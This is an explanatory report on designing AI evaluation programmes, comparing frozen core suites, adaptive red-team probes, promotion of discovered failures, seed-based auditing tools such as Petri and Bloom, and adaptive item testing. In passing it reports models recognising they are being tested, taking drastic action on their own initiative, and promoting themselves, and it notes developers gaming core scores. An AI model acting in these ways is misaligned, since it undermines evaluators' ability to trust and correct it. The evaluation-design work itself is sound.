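In the simplest design, the evaluator runs a frozen core suite on every model. They also run an adaptive probe, setting its budget, method and stopping rule before it starts. They publish the probe results beside the core score, with enough detail for another team to check them. The probe results never change the core, so core scores stay comparable across models and years. Probe results are comparable only between models tested with the same search procedure.

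Averaging the two results would lose this advantage. Suppose a model passes 90% of the core and resists 12 of 20 attack campaigns, for an average of 75%. If it later resists only 6 of 20 campaigns from a better attacker, the average falls to 60% although the model is the same. Ulurmak and Kurban also argue against a single safety score. In their audit of ten models, they report capability, behaviour under attack and the developer's disclosures as separate layers of evidence.

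The weakness of this design is that the evaluator never adds the probe's findings to the core. If a search finds a serious failure in March, the evaluator has no routine way to check whether models released in September share it.

### Adding discovered failures to the core

The second design turns failures into permanent tasks, an idea that *CART* also suggests. After a search finds a failure, the evaluator keeps the scenario fixed, writes a grader, checks that a correct response is possible, and adds the task to the next version of the core. Every model gets the same tasks within a version, and the tasks kept from the old version link it to the new one.

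A suite built from one model's failures is unfair to that model. Suppose models A and B are equally able and each fails 20% of 1,000 candidate tasks. The evaluator searched only with A, so the suite contains only the 200 tasks that A failed. If A keeps failing them and B's failures are unrelated to A's, the scores are as follows.

| Tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 candidates | 80% | 80% |
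| The 200 that A failed | 0% | 80% |
| 800 old core tasks plus those 200 | 64% | 80% |

The last row assumes that both models pass 80% of the old tasks. Error bars won't reveal the problem, because B really does better on these 200 tasks. Even if the models share many weaknesses and B fails half of these tasks, it would still lead by 50 points on them.

Promoting tasks that A failed also distorts the trend line. If next year's model C is no better than A but has different weaknesses, it will also pass about 80% of the promoted tasks. Scores on those tasks would then rise from 0% to 80% even though the models had not improved.

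### Evidence of the bias

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 language models in turn to filter the easy examples out of four datasets. Most models had scored 80–90% on one dataset, MNLI. After the strongest model was used to filter it, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. The ranking of models changed with the choice of filter, partly because scores so close to chance are noisy. Models built on the same base model as the filter did much worse. The filter also tended to keep examples on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the "hard" examples may have had doubtful answers.

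Some newer benchmarks use a panel of models and drop the questions that too many of them answer correctly. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) shows why a panel does not remove the bias against the models used for filtering. Suppose a question is kept only if fewer than half of four models, one of which is A, get it right. A's answer matters only when exactly one of the other three is right, in which case the question is kept if A is wrong and dropped if A is right. Being on the panel can therefore never raise A's score on the remaining questions, compared with having an outside model in its place.

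This result holds exactly when the same answers decide the selection and count towards the score. New answers could differ, but Li found that the penalty carried over to another prompt format on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench. An evaluator therefore can't rely on rewording a task to remove the bias. Filling half the panel with models from one line also put that line's other models at a modest disadvantage.

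The effect can be small in practice. Li examined the questions that MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, kept from an older benchmark. The order of models changed more than chance would explain, but mainly among models that scored close to guessing and among descendants of Llama 2, whose model line had half of the panel's votes. He did not establish any reversal among the panel models and models not derived from them. A is worse off in the example because it alone determined which tasks were kept.

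### Making promoted tasks fairer

**Searching against several models** spreads the penalty among them. If the evaluator promotes every task that A or B failed, the suite gains 360 tasks (200 + 200 − 40 that both failed). A and B each pass 44% of these, but model C, which was not used in the search, passes 80%. The evaluator should also limit how many tasks come from each model, because the contributions can be uneven. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (2023) used three models to select items for a test of social bias, and one of them, ELECTRA, supplied the most difficult items.

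**Retesting before admission** removes flukes but not the bias. Suppose A always fails 100 candidate tasks and fails another 200 half the time. It fails about 200 tasks on the first run, and about 150 of those again on a retest. If the evaluator admits all 200, A will pass about 25% of them next time. If the evaluator admits only the 150, A will pass about 17%. The retest makes the suite slightly harder for A because it discards tasks that A failed by chance. Retesting is still worthwhile, since a suite shouldn't contain failures that hardly ever recur, and a person can check the answer key at the same time.

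A stable set of old tasks lets readers notice the problem. In the example, A and B tie on the 800 old tasks, which makes their 80-point difference on the new ones suspicious. The evaluator should therefore report the new tasks separately until there are several models that played no part in the search. Even then, a close relative of A may be at a disadvantage.

Recording which model each promoted task came from also helps, because the evaluator can then compare A's score on the tasks that came from B with B's score on the tasks that came from A. In the example, both scores are 80%, which correctly shows that the models are equally able.

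Promotion also conflicts with disclosure. A developer needs the details of a failure to fix it, but can also use them to train on the task. The evaluator can give the developer the original transcript and add to the core a new private task that tests the same weakness.

### Scenarios generated from published seeds

The third design freezes the instructions for creating a test and lets the conversation adapt. For example, Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a seed, which is a short description of a situation to investigate, such as a user in a manic episode who wants encouragement. According to the tool's documentation (Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*), an auditor model invents the user, writes the target model's instructions, and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns by default. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point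 and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript on up to 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy.

Every model starts from the same published seeds, but no two conversations are the same. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each model on 181 seeds with two different auditors, and three models judged each of that model's 362 transcripts. Using several auditors and judges makes the result depend less on any one of them. But the 1,086 scores per model come from only 181 situations, so they are far from independent. Anthropic also warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds give an opportunity for each behaviour.

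Seeds need version numbers for the same reason that tasks do. Anthropic rewrote some seeds to make the scenarios more realistic and added a classifier that rejects implausible messages from the auditor. The two changes together cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. Several models also took less drastic action on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunities for misconduct, which were now less obvious. Anyone who compared scores from before and after the rewrite could have mistaken these missed opportunities for safer behaviour.

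*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool to Petri that measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. A researcher supplies a seed file containing a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts and the settings. In four stages, the tool works out what to look for, writes scenarios, holds the conversations and judges them. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. Bloom does not go back and retry as Petri does, so the rate is easier to interpret. Gupta and colleagues recommend finding a behaviour with Petri and then measuring it with Bloom.

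Bloom separated nine of ten models that had been instructed to behave oddly from their normal versions. In the tenth case, the normal model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, agreed fairly well with human scores on 40 transcripts (a correlation of 0.86).

The results depend heavily on the model that holds the conversations. One of the altered models was meant to become more and more cheerful. Its average score was about 6 points higher than the normal model's when most of the other models played the user, but only 1 point higher when GPT-5 did. The evaluating model's settings also matter. When Gupta and colleagues changed how much it reasoned, the rankings of four Claude models for self-preference agreed only weakly (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement), although Sonnet 4.5 stayed the least biased. A published seed file is therefore of little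 use without the exact models that ran it, and once a company withdraws one of them, new scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

An evaluator can choose how much of the test to fix. If only the seed file is fixed, Bloom writes new scenarios each time, so the evaluator can compare two models only on their overall rates. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, generates scenarios in a separate step, so the evaluator can save them, give the same ones to every model, and make paired comparisons. For exact comparability, Bloom can also send every model identical single messages, but the test then becomes an ordinary fixed suite with no adaptation.

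Each saved scenario still needs to be run several times. When Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario five times, those with middling average scores varied the most, because small differences early in a conversation could change the outcome. Both tools also simulate the user and, by default, the results of the target's actions, so they may miss behaviour that depends on real consequences. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to check whether code works or a proof is right.

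Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, with version 3.0 in May 2026 so that outsiders would see Petri's results as neutral (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Neutrality matters for a shared standard because Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

### Choosing tasks from a calibrated bank

The fourth design comes from computerised school tests, which give a pupil harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. The evaluator first runs many models on a fixed bank of tasks and estimates each task's difficulty b and steepness a. A new model starts with a task of middling difficulty. After each answer, software updates its estimate of the model's ability θ and picks the task with the most information,

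I = a²P(1 − P),

where P is the model's predicted chance of success. The test stops after a set number of tasks or when the standard error of θ, roughly 1/√(sum of I), is small enough.

A task is most informative when the model has a 50% chance of solving it. With a = 1, such a task provides 0.25 units of information, while a task the model would solve 95% of the time provides 0.0475. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 45 tasks of the first kind or 234 of the second.

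The ability estimates stay comparable, but the evaluator loses most of the task-by-task comparison because the models attempt different tasks. This design also doesn't search for unknown failures, since every task is already in the bank. It may even hide some, because a model that does well on hard tasks is seldom given easy ones, including any it would unexpectedly fail.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, an adaptive testing system calibrated on more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, ATLAS used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items to estimate a model's accuracy with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. Using 100 random items gave an error of 2.4 points. On WinoGrande, another reasoning test, 70 adaptive items gave an error of 4.8 points and 100 random items gave 4.9. Most of the reduction in items therefore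 came from using a sample instead of the full test, and adaptive choice roughly halved the size of that sample. Errors of this size would hide the gap between many leading models.

Adaptive item selection gives more mixed results on safety benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, model rankings from 6 adaptively chosen items had a correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark's rankings, compared with 0.73 for 6 random items. With 38 items, random selection did nearly as well as adaptive selection. Adaptive selection had no clear advantage on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, it did not reach a correlation of 0.90 even with 3,000 items, while random selection reached it with about 556.

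A ranking can also contain many mistakes despite a high rank correlation. Spagliardi and colleagues ranked ten models at a time. If a short test swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on, the correlation would still be 0.94. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) reports that an adaptive method using 2% of the full budget reached a Kendall's τ of 0.75. Assuming no ties, it ordered about seven in eight pairs of models correctly, compared with about four in five for random sampling. Such tests can sort models into broad groups, but they are a poor basis for choosing between closely ranked models. Six items are also too few to show whether a model is safe across AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories.

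*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) provides the most practical comparison. It studies a data-analysis agent whose developers repeatedly test it on 519 questions, with each run taking about three hours. She and Lin calibrated each method on 287 past runs and tested it on the next 287. The table shows each method's average error in estimating the full score, in percentage points.

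| Questions used | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |

With only 50 questions, the simpler adaptive method did worse than random choice, with an error of 6.46 points compared with 4.41. The more complex method was the most accurate, but the team adopted the fixed subset, whose questions were spread across the range of difficulty. It was simpler to operate, the questions could run in parallel, and the developers could see which ones had changed from one version to the next. She and Lin recommend recalibrating after major changes and periodically running the full benchmark.

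Calibration is the main obstacle for other evaluators. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that a calibrated bank may not exist for a new benchmark. Calibration estimates also become less accurate for newer models. When Li and colleagues calibrated ATLAS on models released before May 2024 and tested it on later ones, its average error on a set of science questions rose from about 3.3 to 4.5 points. The strongest models are the hardest to place. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that the usual information estimates collapse for many items at the extremes of ability, so the software has little basis for choosing between those items.

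Adaptive choice is therefore best for a developer who has to screen hundreds of versions of a model. An independent evaluator who tests ten models a year has too few results to calibrate an item bank and is better off with a fixed subset. Spagliardi and colleagues also recommend a fixed subset when comparability matters most.

### A year's programme with 10,000 runs

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator expects ten new models next year and can do 10,000 runs. A run is one attempt at a core task or one probing conversation. The core has 150 tasks, 30 in each of five areas. The evaluator could divide the runs as follows.

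| Share | Runs | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 6,000 | 10 models × 150 tasks × 4 runs |
| Old models | 1,800 | 600 for a control model and 1,200 for linking the next version |
| Triggered probes | 1,200 | 3 probes × 400 conversations |
| Probes made regardless | 1,000 | 10 models × 10 campaigns × 10 conversations |

The **core** is used to compare models and track the trend. Suppose the difference between two models' results on a task has a standard deviation of 0.3 after averaging four runs. The paired standard error is then 0.3/√150, or about 2.4 points, and the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6.9 points. The core stays the same all year, so this holds for any two of the ten models.

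The reserve for **old models** helps keep results comparable over time. Four times a year, the evaluator checks the set-up by running its control model once on the whole core, where a shift of more than five or six points would be a warning. In the last quarter, the evaluator runs each of four existing models four times on each of 75 tasks that it may add to the next version. It can then see which failures recur and link the new tasks to the old ones while all four models are still available.

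For **triggered probes**, the evaluator announces in January that it will probe any model whose score in any of the five areas differs by more than three standard errors from the score of the same developer's previous model. With 30 tasks per area, one standard error is 5.5 points, so the threshold is about 16 points. A rise in hacking ability or a fall in refusals of harmful requests could trigger a probe.

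The threshold has to be this high because the evaluator makes 50 comparisons a year (ten models in five areas). A threshold of two standard errors would trigger about two probes a year by chance alone, which would use up most of the money. A threshold of three would trigger about one every seven years. Each probe consists of 20 campaigns against the new model and 20 against its predecessor, with ten conversations per campaign. This can detect a large change, such as a rise in successful campaigns from 20% to 60%, but not a small one. If more than three models cross the threshold, the evaluator starts with those that changed the most, measured in standard errors. If fewer do, it spends the remaining runs on extra campaigns against models it picks at random.

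The **probes made regardless** are ten campaigns run on every model, whatever its scores, to cover what the trigger misses. Even a true change of 16 points would cross the threshold only about half the time, and a weakness that no core task touches would never cross it. A developer could also keep its core scores steady by training on similar tasks. If all ten campaigns find nothing, that is weak evidence that the model is safe, but the probes can find new failures to promote, and they also test the trigger. If they find serious failures as often in models that didn't cross the threshold as in models that did, the evaluator should change the trigger.

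### Does a hybrid double the cost?

Running two kinds of test could mean paying for two sets of tools, skills and reports, but probing takes only 22% of the runs in the invented programme. Using those 2,200 runs on the core instead would allow about 205 core tasks and reduce the smallest reliably detectable gap from 6.9 to 5.9 points. That one-point improvement is small compared with the benefit of probing every model.

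The budget must also cover people to design the probes, read the transcripts and confirm the failures, and an hour of an expert's time may cost more than dozens of runs. Shared tools such as Petri reduce the design work but not the reading. A small team could start with a shorter core. In She and Lin's data, a fixed subset of 200 questions estimated the full score to within 1.4 points on average and saved over 60% of the runs. A team that can't read all its probe transcripts should probe fewer models, because unread transcripts are of very little use.

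### Will the core score crowd out the probe's findings?

A probe result such as "four of ten campaigns succeeded under these conditions" doesn't fit into a headline or league table the way a core score does. A developer can advertise the score and leave out the probe result. Customers may then treat a high core score as a general mark of quality, even if the probe found a way to extract their data.

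The evaluator can make this harder by publishing both results on the same page and the same day, with the worst confirmed failure directly below the score. It can also decide in advance which findings override the score, so that the probe affects the recommendation without being turned into a number. For example, it might withhold any recommendation for use with customer data until a confirmed data leak is fixed, whatever the core score.

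These measures can't stop other people from copying only the score. Delaying the core results until the probe is finished would help, but it would slow publication. Merging the results into one number would put the probe in the headline, but the number would then change whenever the attacker improved. The opposite problem is that one alarming transcript can get all the attention even though the behaviour is very rare. The evaluator can help prevent this by publishing campaign counts next to each failure.
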